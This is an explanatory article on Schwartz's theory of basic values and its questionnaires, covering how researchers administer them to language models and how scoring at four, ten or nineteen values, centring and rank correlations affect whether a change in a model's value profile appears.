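# Measuring language models' values with Schwartz questionnaires at four, ten and nineteen values

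## Schwartz's values and the questionnaires that measure them

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of basic human values in 1992, and he and his colleagues have since written several questionnaires to measure those values. In most of them, people read short descriptions of other people and rate how much each one is "like me". Researchers turn the ratings into scores for values such as security, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Psychologists have used these questionnaires around the world, and computer scientists now also give them to large language models to see which values a model's answers favour and whether those preferences change between versions or conversations.

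Researchers can combine the same questionnaire ratings into four broad scores, ten narrower ones or nineteen narrower still. In principle, a model can therefore seem stable at one level of detail and changed at another. Suppose that a model's ratings rise by one point on every item about personal safety and fall by one point on every item about a strong state and social order, with equally many items of each kind. Its score for security, one of the ten values, doesn't change. With nineteen values, security–personal and security–societal are scored separately, so the first rises by a point and the second falls by a point. Experiments can show how often real models behave like this, but interpreting the results requires knowing what the values are and what each questionnaire can measure.

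### What Schwartz means by a value

Schwartz defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in a person's life. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) takes this wording from his earlier work. The word "transsituational" distinguishes values from attitudes. Honesty can matter to someone at the office, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns one particular thing, such as a tax or a political party.

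Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gave an example of what goes wrong when a survey mixes the two up. (He wrote it for the European Social Survey, a large recurring survey that later adopted his method.) A popular four-question test sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" partly by whether they picked "fighting rising prices" as a goal for their country. When researchers replaced that option with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high, so the test was picking up the state of the economy along with people's values.

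The other important part of the definition is "varying in importance". Nearly everybody is in favour of safety, kindness and pleasure, and people differ mainly in what they put first when they cannot have everything. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The trade-off between values guides the action, so the scores should show relative priorities. Researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting a respondent's mean answer over all items, which removes the difference between people who rate everything highly and people who rate everything in the middle. The centred scores together form the respondent's value profile.

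Schwartz derived his ten basic values from three requirements of human existence: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. He included conformity, for instance, because groups fall apart unless their members restrain impulses that would hurt others. A language model has no body to keep safe and no group to survive in, so this derivation gives no reason to expect a model to have the same values. If a model's answers follow the human pattern, the human writing in its training data is a more likely source than these requirements.

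### The value circle

Schwartz also arranges the values in a ring, the value circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power and achievement are neighbours, because personal success tends to bring standing and authority. Achievement and benevolence lie far apart, since pursuing one's own success can get in the way of helping others. Tradition and conformity are especially close because both subordinate the self to what others expect. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that these expectations come from parents, teachers and bosses in the case of conformity, and from religious and cultural customs in the case of tradition.

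The ring can be summarised as two pairs of opposing groups, called higher-order values. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence).

If the values form a ring, and an outside characteristic correlates most strongly with one of them, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Among 200 Israelis, Schwartz found that religiosity correlated at 0.48 with tradition, 0.17 with conformity, 0.07 with security and 0.03 with benevolence. The correlations then turned negative, reaching −0.21 for hedonism on the far side. Stimulation was slightly out of sequence, at −0.08 where its neighbour self-direction had −0.16, but real data usually fit the predicted pattern only about this closely.

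The ring has no fixed number of values. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare it to the colour circle, where each hue blends into the next. In 1992 Schwartz wrote, "Our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary," and added that a later theory might replace the ten values with a division that predicts more. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), which quotes that sentence, divides the same ring into nineteen refined values and reports that people in ten countries distinguished them.

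Under the nineteen-value theory, it is legitimate to divide the values into nineteen, ten, four or even two, depending on the purpose. The boundaries between values are arbitrary, but their order around the ring is a claim that data could refute. A coarser division can hide a change, just as a wall repainted from lime to olive changes colour on a chart with nineteen colour names but stays green on a chart with four.

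### Four, ten and nineteen values

The table shows how the divisions into four, ten and nineteen values correspond. Its rows follow the order around the circle that Schwartz and colleagues proposed in 2012, though in their data benevolence and universalism were swapped. An asterisk marks a borderline case.

| Refined value (19) | Goal, in short | Basic value (10) | Higher-order value (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
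| Self-direction–thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas | Self-direction | Openness to change |
| Self-direction–action | Freedom to decide what one does | Self-direction | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | Stimulation | Openness to change |
| Hedonism* | Pleasure | Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
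| Power–dominance | Control over people | Power | Self-enhancement |
| Power–resources | Control of money and other resources | Power | Self-enhancement |
| Face* | A good public image, no humiliation | None | Between self-enhancement and conservation |
| Security–personal | Safety in one's own surroundings | Security | Conservation |
| Security–societal | Safety and stability in society | Security | Conservation |
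| Tradition | Upkeep of cultural, family or religious customs | Tradition | Conservation |
| Conformity–rules | Obedience to rules and laws | Conformity | Conservation |
| Conformity–interpersonal | Not upsetting other people | Conformity | Conservation |
| Humility* | A sense of one's own smallness in the scheme of things | None | Between conservation and self-transcendence |
| Benevolence–caring | The welfare of people close to one | Benevolence | Self-transcendence |
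| Benevolence–dependability | Being someone the group can rely on | Benevolence | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–concern | Equality and justice for everyone | Universalism | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–nature | Protection of the natural environment | Universalism | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism–tolerance | Acceptance of people unlike oneself | Universalism | Self-transcendence |

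The few values that lie on the border between two groups cause a disproportionate amount of trouble. Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement, though Schwartz and colleagues found it closer to openness to change in about two thirds of samples. Face combines the wish for status, which belongs with power, and the wish to avoid shame, which belongs with security. Humility can come from concern for others or from doing what others expect.

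Hedonism, face and humility each border two of the four groups, so researchers who score at four values must assign each one to a group or leave it out. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, a study that used a Polish version of the newest questionnaire, counted hedonism as openness to change, face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation. That choice is reasonable, but with two possible groups for each value there are eight ways to assign all three, and more if some researchers drop a value, so two papers can both report a "conservation" score based on different items.

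With ten values the difficulty is different, because neither face nor humility has a matching basic value. The 1992 theory did not treat them as separate values. The definition of power included prestige, and some of the items for tradition were really about modesty.

### The four questionnaires

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares Schwartz's four main questionnaires for adults and adolescents. SVS stands for Schwartz Value Survey and PVQ for Portrait Values Questionnaire.

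| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents rate | Answer scale | Resolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | Abstract terms, each with a short gloss | −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) | 4, 10 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Two-sentence portraits of a person | Six answers, "not like me at all" to "very much like me" | 4, 10 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Two-sentence portraits | The same six answers | 4, 10 |
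| PVQ-RR | 57 | One-sentence portraits | The same six answers | 4, 10, 19 |

The SVS is the oldest and most direct of the questionnaires. Respondents first choose their most and least important values from the list as anchors, then rate terms such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)" as guiding principles in their lives. This requires a good deal of abstract thought, and people with little schooling had difficulty with it.

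Schwartz therefore wrote the portrait questionnaires, which never mention values. One PVQ-40 portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich" and goes on to mention money and expensive things. A respondent who finds this man similar to himself scores higher on power. Respondents always rate how much the person is like them, not how much they are like the person. Schwartz chose this direction of comparison because it keeps attention on the one thing the portrait describes, while the reverse encourages people to think about everything else they know about themselves. Somebody rewriting the instructions as a prompt for a model could easily reverse the comparison.

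The PVQ-21 is the short version that Schwartz proposed for the European Social Survey. It has two items for each basic value except universalism, which has three because it has three distinct parts: understanding of others, concern for society and care for nature. The survey used the PVQ-21 in its first eleven rounds and replaced it with a 20-item scale in the twelfth, in 2025–26. The new scale, described in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025), has shorter, gender-neutral portraits, and researchers can score it at ten or nineteen values. Scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

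Schwartz wrote the PVQ-RR to measure the nineteen refined values. It is the last in a series of revisions that began with the 2012 paper. It has three items for each value, and each item is a single sentence, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. This format resolves a complaint about the older portraits, whose two sentences sometimes called for different answers.

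The SVS and the PVQ-RR both have 57 items, so "the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire" could mean either, although they differ in wording, response scale and how finely they divide the values. The numbers assigned to the six answers in the portrait questionnaires also vary. Schwartz and Cieciuch count from 1 for "not like me at all" up to 6 for "very much like me". The European Social Survey used the reverse order, with 1 for "very much like me", according to the PVQ-21 documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute. If a researcher confuses the two codings, a model's highest priority will appear to be its lowest.

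### Why some answers cannot give nineteen scores

Although the ten-value questionnaires cover the whole circle, the PVQ-40's items cannot be re-sorted to measure all nineteen values. Schwartz and colleagues showed this by going through the items value by value. No item concerns face. Power–resources has one item, the portrait of the man who wants to be rich, and universalism–tolerance has one, about listening to people who are different. Three of the four benevolence items concern caring, and the fourth mixes devotion to close others with loyalty to friends, so no item measures dependability alone.

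Measuring a value with a single item is a weakness, because researchers can't check that item against others that should agree with it, but it doesn't rule out measuring the value. The European Social Survey's new scale uses one item for each of eighteen of the nineteen values and two for achievement. Its designers accept this weakness to keep the questionnaire short. A missing item is a more serious problem, because no scoring rule can recover an opinion about public humiliation that a respondent never gave.

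The PVQ-RR has items for all nineteen values, and Schwartz's manual for it, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), explains how to score the same answers as nineteen, ten or higher-order values. Researchers who keep the individual answers can therefore rescore them later with a different number of values. If they publish only averages for the ten values, other researchers can't calculate scores for the nineteen.

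Even at ten values, the questionnaires measure slightly different things. Two of the PVQ-40's four tradition items concern humility, one about being modest and the other about being satisfied with what one has. The PVQ-RR's 2012 forerunner has three tradition items, which concern only customs and beliefs, and separate items for humility. A modest person with no interest in religion or custom would therefore get a middling tradition score from the PVQ-40 and a low one from the newer items.

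### Two choices that studies merge

A study of values in language models thus involves choosing which questionnaire to give and at what resolution to score the answers. Papers often report these as a single decision. The choice of questionnaire can limit the resolution. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), which used models to simulate human populations, gave them the PVQ-40, which can be scored for at most ten values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gave models both the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-RR and averaged the results over the ten basic values, although the PVQ-RR answers would have supported nineteen.

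Studies of language models that give the questionnaire to people often score the answers on nineteen values. *AI and My Values* (2026), which examined how well chatbots can pick up a person's values from casual conversation, scored its participants' PVQ-RR answers as nineteen centred values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) scored 959 Americans in much the same way, then selected 152 of their profiles, as different from one another as possible, to serve as the users to whom models should adapt.

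A study can report Schwartz scores without using a Schwartz questionnaire. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used about 31.8 million queries to profile 106 models on the ten values, but its questions came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on many subjects. The researchers marked each question as counting for or against one or more of the values, then added up the models' answers. Schwartz called this kind of inference hazardous in 2003 because several values may lie behind any one opinion. The profiles also depend on how the annotators sorted the questions. Sharing the same ten labels does not make these profiles comparable with those from the PVQ-40.

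To test how much the choice of questionnaire matters by itself, Schwartz had Israeli students answer both the SVS and an early PVQ, and compared their scores on the same ten values. For the group as a whole, the values ranked almost identically on the two questionnaires, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of averages. Individual students' scores agreed less closely, with correlations between the two scores for the same value ranging from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation.

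A language model may look different in two papers because they used different questionnaires. To measure how the number of values affects the results, researchers need to score one set of answers at several levels, such as four, ten and nineteen values, and change nothing else. They can measure the effect of the questionnaire only by giving the same model two questionnaires and scoring both at ten values.

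### How a language model takes a questionnaire

The procedure is simple but involves many small decisions. A researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives, with the instructions, the possible answers and either one portrait or the whole questionnaire. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares earlier studies, lists one by Rozen and colleagues that put all 57 PVQ-RR items to six models in one administration, and another by Zhang and Han in which 30 models answered the SVS with bare numbers. Other researchers ask for the answer in words. The original portraits come in male and female versions to match the respondent, which makes little sense for a model, so *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) used "they" throughout. It also presented the answer scale in both directions and averaged the results, because the order of options affects models'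 answers. The prompt may include a persona, an instruction to answer as a particular person or kind of person. Researchers also choose a temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. Answers hardly vary from run to run at zero but do at higher settings, so researchers repeat the questionnaire and average the results.

It is harder to define one respondent when the respondent is a model. A person gives one set of answers on a given day, while a model can produce thousands. A researcher may average these into a single profile or, when each run has a different persona, treat the runs as separate respondents. A model's value profile therefore always describes how the model answers when asked in a particular way.

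*STONIC* (2026), a paper on what such measurements can support, points out that portrait questionnaires infer priorities from responses and do not observe values directly. The same is true for people, who may profess values they do not live by. In response to this objection, Schwartz collected studies linking people's scores to how they vote, what they buy and what they study at university. A link between a model's scores and its conduct needs separate evidence. A model may rate a caring person as "very much like me" because of training in politeness, a persona in the prompt or a more stable disposition, and its benevolence score would be the same in each case.

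## What combining values does to a score

Researchers score a Schwartz questionnaire with a few averages and one subtraction. These steps determine which changes in a respondent's answers appear in the results.

### From answers to scores

To score the PVQ-RR, researchers first average the three items of each refined value, which gives nineteen raw scores between 1 and 6. They then centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's mean answer over all 57 items. To get a broader value, they average the refined values that belong to it. If rᵢ is the raw score for refined value i, and M is the mean of all the items, then

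cᵢ = rᵢ − M  and  C_g = (1/n_g) Σcᵢ

where cᵢ is the centred score, C_g is the score for a broader group g, and the sum covers the n_g refined values in that group. Researchers can subtract M before or after averaging. Nezlek (2025), in *Rethinking vegetarianism*, subtracted it from every single item, whereas the instructions from GESIS subtract it from each value's raw score, and the results are identical.

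The weights affect the score. Universalism covers three refined values and benevolence covers two, so universalism has a weight of three fifths if a researcher averages all five to get self-transcendence, but one half if the researcher averages the two basic values. A respondent with 1.0 on universalism and 0 on benevolence would score 0.6 with the first method and 0.5 with the second. The PVQ-40 has a similar problem because its values have three to six items each. Carepatron's *portrait values questionnaire*, a fill-in template of the PVQ-40, has users add the basic values instead of averaging them, so conservation (three values) tends to get more extreme scores than self-transcendence (two).

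Researchers also have to decide which items go into M. *Parent-child proximity and personality* dropped humility because its three items hardly varied together (Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was 0.476), but still subtracted the mean of all 57 items, including those three. That is reasonable, but the eighteen remaining scores no longer add up to zero the way all nineteen would.

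### Where face and humility go

Schwartz and Cieciuch formed the ten basic values from PVQ-RR answers by recombining the parts of the six values that the newer theory had divided. They kept stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition as they were. Tradition therefore does not include humility, although it does in the PVQ-40, and face is not part of any of the ten scores.

To form the four higher-order values, Schwartz and Cieciuch correlated each borderline value with its two neighbouring groups in 49 cultural samples, and assigned it to the group with the higher correlation in most samples. Face went to conservation, humility to self-transcendence and hedonism to openness to change.

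Other researchers do it differently. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, as mentioned earlier, put face in self-enhancement and humility in conservation. *The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”*, a study of gaps between people's values and their behaviour, put both in conservation. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, left both out of the four scores but kept them in M. (They were testing whether a conversation with a chatbot shifts people's own priorities.)

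How much does this matter? Schwartz and Cieciuch give the median centred score of each refined value across their 49 groups. Averaging those medians under each convention gives a rough idea:

| Convention | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left out (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.11 | −0.89 |
| Face in conservation, humility in self-transcendence (Schwartz and Cieciuch) | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.08 | −0.89 |
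| Face in self-enhancement, humility in conservation (*Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*) | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Both in conservation (*The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”*) | 0.46 | 0.32 | −0.10 | −0.89 |

The order of the four groups is the same in every row. But adding humility to self-transcendence shrinks its lead over openness to change from 0.13 to 0.02, and adding face to self-enhancement raises that group's score by almost a quarter of a point. Self-enhancement is the most sensitive group because it has only three refined values without face. Moving hedonism into self-enhancement, where Nezlek lists it, would also raise that score, from −0.89 to −0.61. A difference of this size between two papers on language models could come entirely from the scoring.

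Rahman and colleagues checked their choice by rescoring the data with face in conservation and humility in self-transcendence. Their main measure, the gap between personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social values (the other two groups), hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.985 between the two versions. But conservation and self-transcendence are both on the social side, so this check does not cover moving face to self-enhancement, which is on the personal side.

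### How averaging hides a change

Suppose that a model answers the PVQ-RR on two occasions. Let δᵢ be the change in refined value i, and let δ̄_g be the average change in the group to which it belongs. Each δᵢ is then the group's average change plus a remainder. If we square all the changes and add them up, the cross terms vanish, because the remainders within a group sum to zero. What is left is

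Σδᵢ² = Σ n_g·δ̄_g² + Σ(δᵢ − δ̄_g)²

where the first sum on the right runs over the groups and the other two run over the refined values. Statisticians use the same split to separate differences between groups from differences within them. The coarse scores keep the n_g·δ̄_g² part, which is the movement that the members of a group share. They lose the rest. The formula assumes that every refined value belongs to exactly one group, so if a researcher leaves out face and humility, their whole squared change is lost as well.

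Suppose security–personal rises by 0.6, security–societal falls by 0.6 and no other value changes. The total squared change across the nineteen values is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The average change in security is zero, so neither the ten-value nor the four-value scores change.

Most cases are less extreme. If security–societal falls by only 0.2, the two changes contribute 0.40 to the total. Security as a whole rises by 0.2, which keeps 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, or a fifth. And if both rise by 0.6, security keeps everything, but conservation doesn't. Its other three values have not moved, so it rises by only 0.24 and keeps 5 × 0.0576 = 0.29 of the original 0.72. (These are centred changes, so in the last two cases small movements elsewhere would have to balance them.)

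Nezlek's data contain a real example, though it compares two groups of people instead of two occasions. Among 1,044 American adults who answered the PVQ-RR, vegetarians scored 0.11 higher than other people on universalism and 0.26 lower on benevolence. Both differences were statistically significant. Averaging over the five refined values of self-transcendence gives a difference of about 0.03, so the single score would keep about 4% of the squared difference that the two basic values show. Nezlek had decided in advance to use ten values, partly because he had found in earlier European survey data that people who scored higher on universalism tended to have more favourable attitudes to minorities, the environment and social benefits, while benevolence was unrelated or negatively related to these attitudes.

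The formula can also be applied to a single profile, using centred scores instead of changes, to measure how much of the contrast between a respondent's priorities remains after values are combined. In the typical human profile, taken from the medians of the 49 groups, the ten basic values keep about 96% of the squared contrast among the nineteen, and the four higher-order values keep about 56% if face and humility are left out. Most of the small loss from nineteen values to ten comes from universalism–nature, which ranks well below the other two parts of universalism. The loss from ten to four is much larger. For example, the low score for self-enhancement combines achievement, which is close to average, with the two power values, which rank at the very bottom.

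These percentages describe the profile of a typical group, and the profile of an individual or a model could be quite different. They also don't measure how much of a *change* would remain after values are combined, since the parts of a value can have similar scores and then diverge.

If the nineteen changes were independent random noise of equal size, each coarse score would keep, on average, as much squared change as one refined value contributes. Four scores would then keep 4/19 of the total, about 21%, and ten would keep 10/19, about 53%. Centring lowers the first figure slightly, to 3/18 or 17%, if the four groups include all nineteen values. The share actually kept between two sets of answers can be calculated from published model scores. If four scores keep far more than a fifth of the change, related values have probably moved together. If they keep about a fifth, the change looks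 like noise, although real changes in unrelated directions would give the same result.

### How averaging reveals a change

Averaging removes noise as well as detail, so a coarse score can be better for detecting change. Suppose the five refined values of self-transcendence each rise by 0.3, and each change has a standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) of 0.15. Dividing each change by its standard error gives z = 2, which would just pass the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 in a single test. But a researcher who tests nineteen values has nineteen chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, raises the threshold to about 3.0, so none of the five changes passes.

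The mean of the five scores also rises by 0.3, but if the errors are independent, its standard error is only 0.15/√5, or about 0.067. That gives z ≈ 4.5, far above the threshold of about 2.5 for four tests. With ten values, universalism has z ≈ 3.5 and benevolence z ≈ 2.83, so both exceed the threshold of 2.81, though benevolence only just does. The same answers therefore show a clear change when scored on four values but no significant change when scored on nineteen.

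The example depends on independent errors. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the standard error of a mean of n values is

0.15 × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

With five values whose errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, z drops from 4.5 to about 2.6, which barely passes. It fails if the correlation is above about 0.55. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging leaves z at 2.

Shared errors are a serious concern for language models. Averaging a hundred runs of the same prompt can remove the chance differences between them, but if the prompt's wording makes the model rate all caring portraits half a point higher, it does so in every run. The standard error calculated from the runs doesn't include this shared error, and neither adding runs nor combining the five values will remove it. An error that raises all 57 answers equally doesn't change the profile, because centring subtracts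 it.

In Nezlek's American sample, vegetarians scored slightly lower than others on both conformity and tradition, but neither difference is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086 and 0.116). Whether the average of the two differs significantly depends on the correlation between their errors. A rough calculation from his published figures gives z ≈ 2.3 if the errors are independent, which would be significant in a single test, but not if the correlation is above about 0.4.

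Psychological scales usually become more reliable when they average more items. In the 49 samples of Schwartz and Cieciuch, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, averaged 0.70 for the nineteen refined values, 0.76 for the ten basic values and 0.84 for the four groups. If all the items in a group were as closely related as those within one refined value, standard formulas would put alpha for the four groups between 0.88 and 0.93. The lower actual figure suggests that the refined values measure somewhat different things.

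Rahman and colleagues used the same effect to shorten the questionnaire. They needed three measurements from each person without repeating any portraits, so they divided the PVQ-RR into three blocks of nineteen items, one for each refined value. With only one item for each value in a block, they did not analyse the nineteen separately. But when 100 other people completed all the items, the four scores from one block correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the full questionnaire. (The block is part of the full questionnaire, so some of that agreement is automatic.)

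### What a change at one resolution implies at another

A coarse score is an average of refined values, so if it truly changes while the scoring stays the same, at least one of those values must have changed in the same direction by at least as much. For example, the average can't rise by 0.3 unless at least one value rises by 0.3 or more. But a refined value can change without changing the coarse score, as the security example shows.

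The condition about scoring is needed because moving face from one group to another can change both scores without a single answer having changed.

A researcher may find a significant change at nineteen values and none at four because opposite movements cancelled, or a significant change at four and none at nineteen because the individual movements were too small to detect. In the second case, it would be wrong to conclude that the refined values were stable. So when two papers disagree about whether a model's values changed, a difference in resolution could explain the disagreement, whichever paper found the change. Readers can tell which explanation is right only from the refined scores and their errors.

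### Rank correlations with few values

Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure ipsative stability, which is how well one respondent's ordering of values is preserved between two occasions. The correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A correlation of 0.8 means different things depending on whether a paper scores four, ten or nineteen values.

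Four values can be arranged in only 24 orders. For four values without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. An identical order gives a correlation of 1. The three orders that swap one pair of neighbours give 0.8, and all the others give 0.6 or less. So if the second order were picked at random, the correlation would be 0.8 or more in four cases out of 24, or one time in six.

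Ten values can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, and a correlation of at least 0.8 arises by chance less than one time in 200. With nineteen values, it is much rarer. The correlations that chance alone produces have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of values. This is 0.58 for four values, 0.33 for ten and 0.24 for nineteen.

Beating random order is also too easy a test. People in most countries rank benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, so two strangers' orderings would usually correlate well above zero. If models also share a common ordering, a correlation of 0.8 between two runs of one model is informative only when compared with the correlation between different models.

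Nineteen values create the opposite problem, because many of the scores are close together. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's medians, benevolence–caring is at 0.79 and benevolence–dependability at 0.73, while the two kinds of self-direction are at 0.60 and 0.58. A little noise can swap neighbours like these, and every swap lowers the correlation even though the respondent's priorities have not meaningfully changed. Luck at four values and noise at nineteen can therefore make the correlation higher at four.

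Rank-order stability compares the ordering of *respondents* on one value, so its chance level depends on the number of respondents, not the number of values. Reliability still affects it. If alpha measures reliability correctly and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the average correlation between occasions would be about 0.84 for the four groups and 0.70 for the nineteen refined values, even if nobody's true priorities changed. A gap of that size is therefore not evidence that narrower values are less stable.

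### How centring ties the scores together

Centred scores show relative importance, so they can't all go up. Suppose a model's raw scores on the five self-transcendence values each rise by one point and all its other answers stay the same. The overall mean M rises by 5/19, or 0.26. After centring, self-transcendence rises by 0.74 instead of 1, and every other value falls by 0.26. A paper might then report that the model cares less about power, although its answers about power haven't changed and power has fallen only relative to the model's overall mean.

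A change in face can have the same effect. If face is included in M but not in any of the four scores, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues, a rise in face alone slightly lowers all four scores.

Centring pushes the correlations between scores in a negative direction, and the effect is stronger when there are fewer scores. If raw scores were independent and equally variable, centring alone would create a correlation of −1/(k − 1) between any two of k scores. For nineteen scores that is about −0.06, which hardly matters. For four groups of equal size it is −0.33. So when researchers find that conservation falls as openness to change rises, some of the negative correlation may come from centring rather than from a conflict between the values.

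The answer scale also limits centred scores. If a model rates nearly every portrait as "like me", with a mean of 5.2, none of its centred scores can be above 0.8, but its lowest could in principle be −4.2. Two models with different means can therefore have different profiles partly because the one with the higher mean can't score as far above its mean.

Schwartz centres scores despite these side effects because trade-offs between values guide action, and because some people rate everything higher than others do.

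Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's mean rating reflects more than a habit of answering high or low. In five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran, the single dimension that explained the most variation in people's answers accounted for 27% to 46% of it. This dimension was almost identical to the mean rating, with correlations of 0.978 to 0.995, so centring removes the largest source of variation in the data. Borg and Bardi think some of this variation may reflect what they call value-guidedness, or how far a person is guided by values of any kind. They expected value-guidedness to go with well-being, tested this on European survey data from 54,673 adults, and concluded that the mean can be meaningful in itself.

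Centring can also change the size of a result a lot. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis in which power correlated with the personality trait agreeableness at −0.57 when researchers had centred the values and at −0.25 when they had not. The two figures come from different studies, so centring may not explain the whole gap. Centring also changes what the correlation measures, from how important power is to agreeable people to how important it is to them compared with their other values.

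Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data*, separates the analyses that need centring from those that should use raw scores. Borg and Bardi note that he has recommended raw scores for multidimensional scaling, which researchers use to draw the values as points on a map and see whether they form a ring. Software can make the choice easy to overlook. The scoring package described in Corbelli's *Computing Personal Values Scores* (2024) centres by default, though users can turn this off with a single setting.

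The case for centring is strong when comparing priorities. It may be stronger for a language model than for a person, because training could plausibly produce a general tendency to agree with portraits. But the mean is still worth reporting. If a new version of a model rates everything a point higher than the old one, the centred profile stays the same and only the raw scores show the change. Rahman and colleagues published the raw group means and the shifts in M alongside their centred results. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, a study of how values lead to actions, went further and repeated its tests on the raw scores. Both checks take almost no extra work once the answers have been collected.

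## What surveys of people show about finer values

Finer scores are useful only if people respond differently to the values they separate. If everyone who cared about personal safety cared just as much about a strong state, two security scores would contain no more information than one. Psychologists have tested this on tens of thousands of people, and their results support most of the nineteen values, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

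### Why ten values became nineteen

The ten-value questionnaires had three recurring problems. The items for a value were often only weakly correlated with one another, which made its score unreliable. Some items correlated with several values instead of one. Neighbouring values could also be so strongly correlated that it was hard to tell which one explained a result.

Schwartz and colleagues traced all of this to how Schwartz had chosen the items. He wanted them to cover everything in a value's definition, so he picked diverse items, which aren't closely correlated. Since neighboring values on the circle blend into each other, some items also touched on a neighboring value. Tradition, which mixed custom with humility, had the lowest reliability of the ten.

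To solve this, they defined more values, each narrow enough to measure with three similar items. To decide where to divide the old ones, they looked at earlier data, including maps of people's answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. The data didn't support some possible divisions. For example, the definition of stimulation mentions excitement, novelty and challenge, but the items for these were close together on the maps, so they kept stimulation as a single value.

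### The 2012 test

In 2010 the team gave a new 57-item questionnaire to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Seven of the countries were wholly or partly in Europe, and the others were Israel, New Zealand and the United States. The team recruited whoever was convenient, and nearly two thirds of the respondents were university students.

They analysed the answers with two methods. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether answers correlate as expected if each set of items reflected one underlying value. Multidimensional scaling draws the items as points on a map, closer together the more strongly people's answers to them correlate.

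In the first factor analysis, which included all 57 items, a common index of fit was 0.869 in the samples that used the usual six answers, below the conventional minimum of 0.90. Schwartz and colleagues then dropped nine items and moved one about loyalty from benevolence–dependability to benevolence–caring, which raised the index to 0.915. In six other samples, which used an eleven-point scale, the index reached only 0.892, perhaps because many answers were missing. The researchers chose these changes by looking at the same data, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a good fit in new samples would have been.

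The maps gave clearer support. In 80% of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own regions, and all 15 maps could be divided into the four higher-order values.

Humility was the weakest of the nineteen values. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.49 with six answer options and 0.38 with eleven. On the combined map for the six-option samples, its items shared a region with conformity–interpersonal, though factor analysis still separated the two. Benevolence–dependability was also weak, since it had little support in earlier data and its loyalty item grouped with the caring items instead.

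The researchers also tested whether the nineteen values could be recombined into ten. They counted face as security and humility as conformity, whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch later left both out of the ten. The fit index was 0.886, slightly below the standard.

### When a finer split changes the conclusion

Distinguishing two values is useful if they have different causes or consequences; being able to separate them statistically isn't enough. Schwartz and colleagues give two examples that had led them to want finer values.

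Self-direction correlates strongly with Openness, one of the Big Five personality traits. In a reanalysis of data from an earlier study of personality and politics, the thought facet of self-direction (having one's own ideas) accounted for this link, but the action facet (making one's own decisions) did not. A single self-direction score would have suggested that open people value every kind of independence.

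The other example comes from a study in Italy, Spain and Germany of how people see the consequences of immigration. In all three countries, concern for societal security, meaning order and stability in society, strongly predicted the belief that immigration has negative consequences, while concern for personal security did not predict it at all. A single security score would have hidden this difference and could easily have led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that people who fear for their own safety see immigration as a threat.

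Correlations with age show similar contrasts. In an earlier Italian sample that answered the PVQ-40, universalism correlated with age at only 0.09. In a new Italian sample recruited the same way, age correlated at 0.26 with universalism–nature, 0.17 with universalism–concern and −0.13 with universalism–tolerance. Older people cared more about nature and equality but less about accepting those who are different, which a single universalism score does not show.

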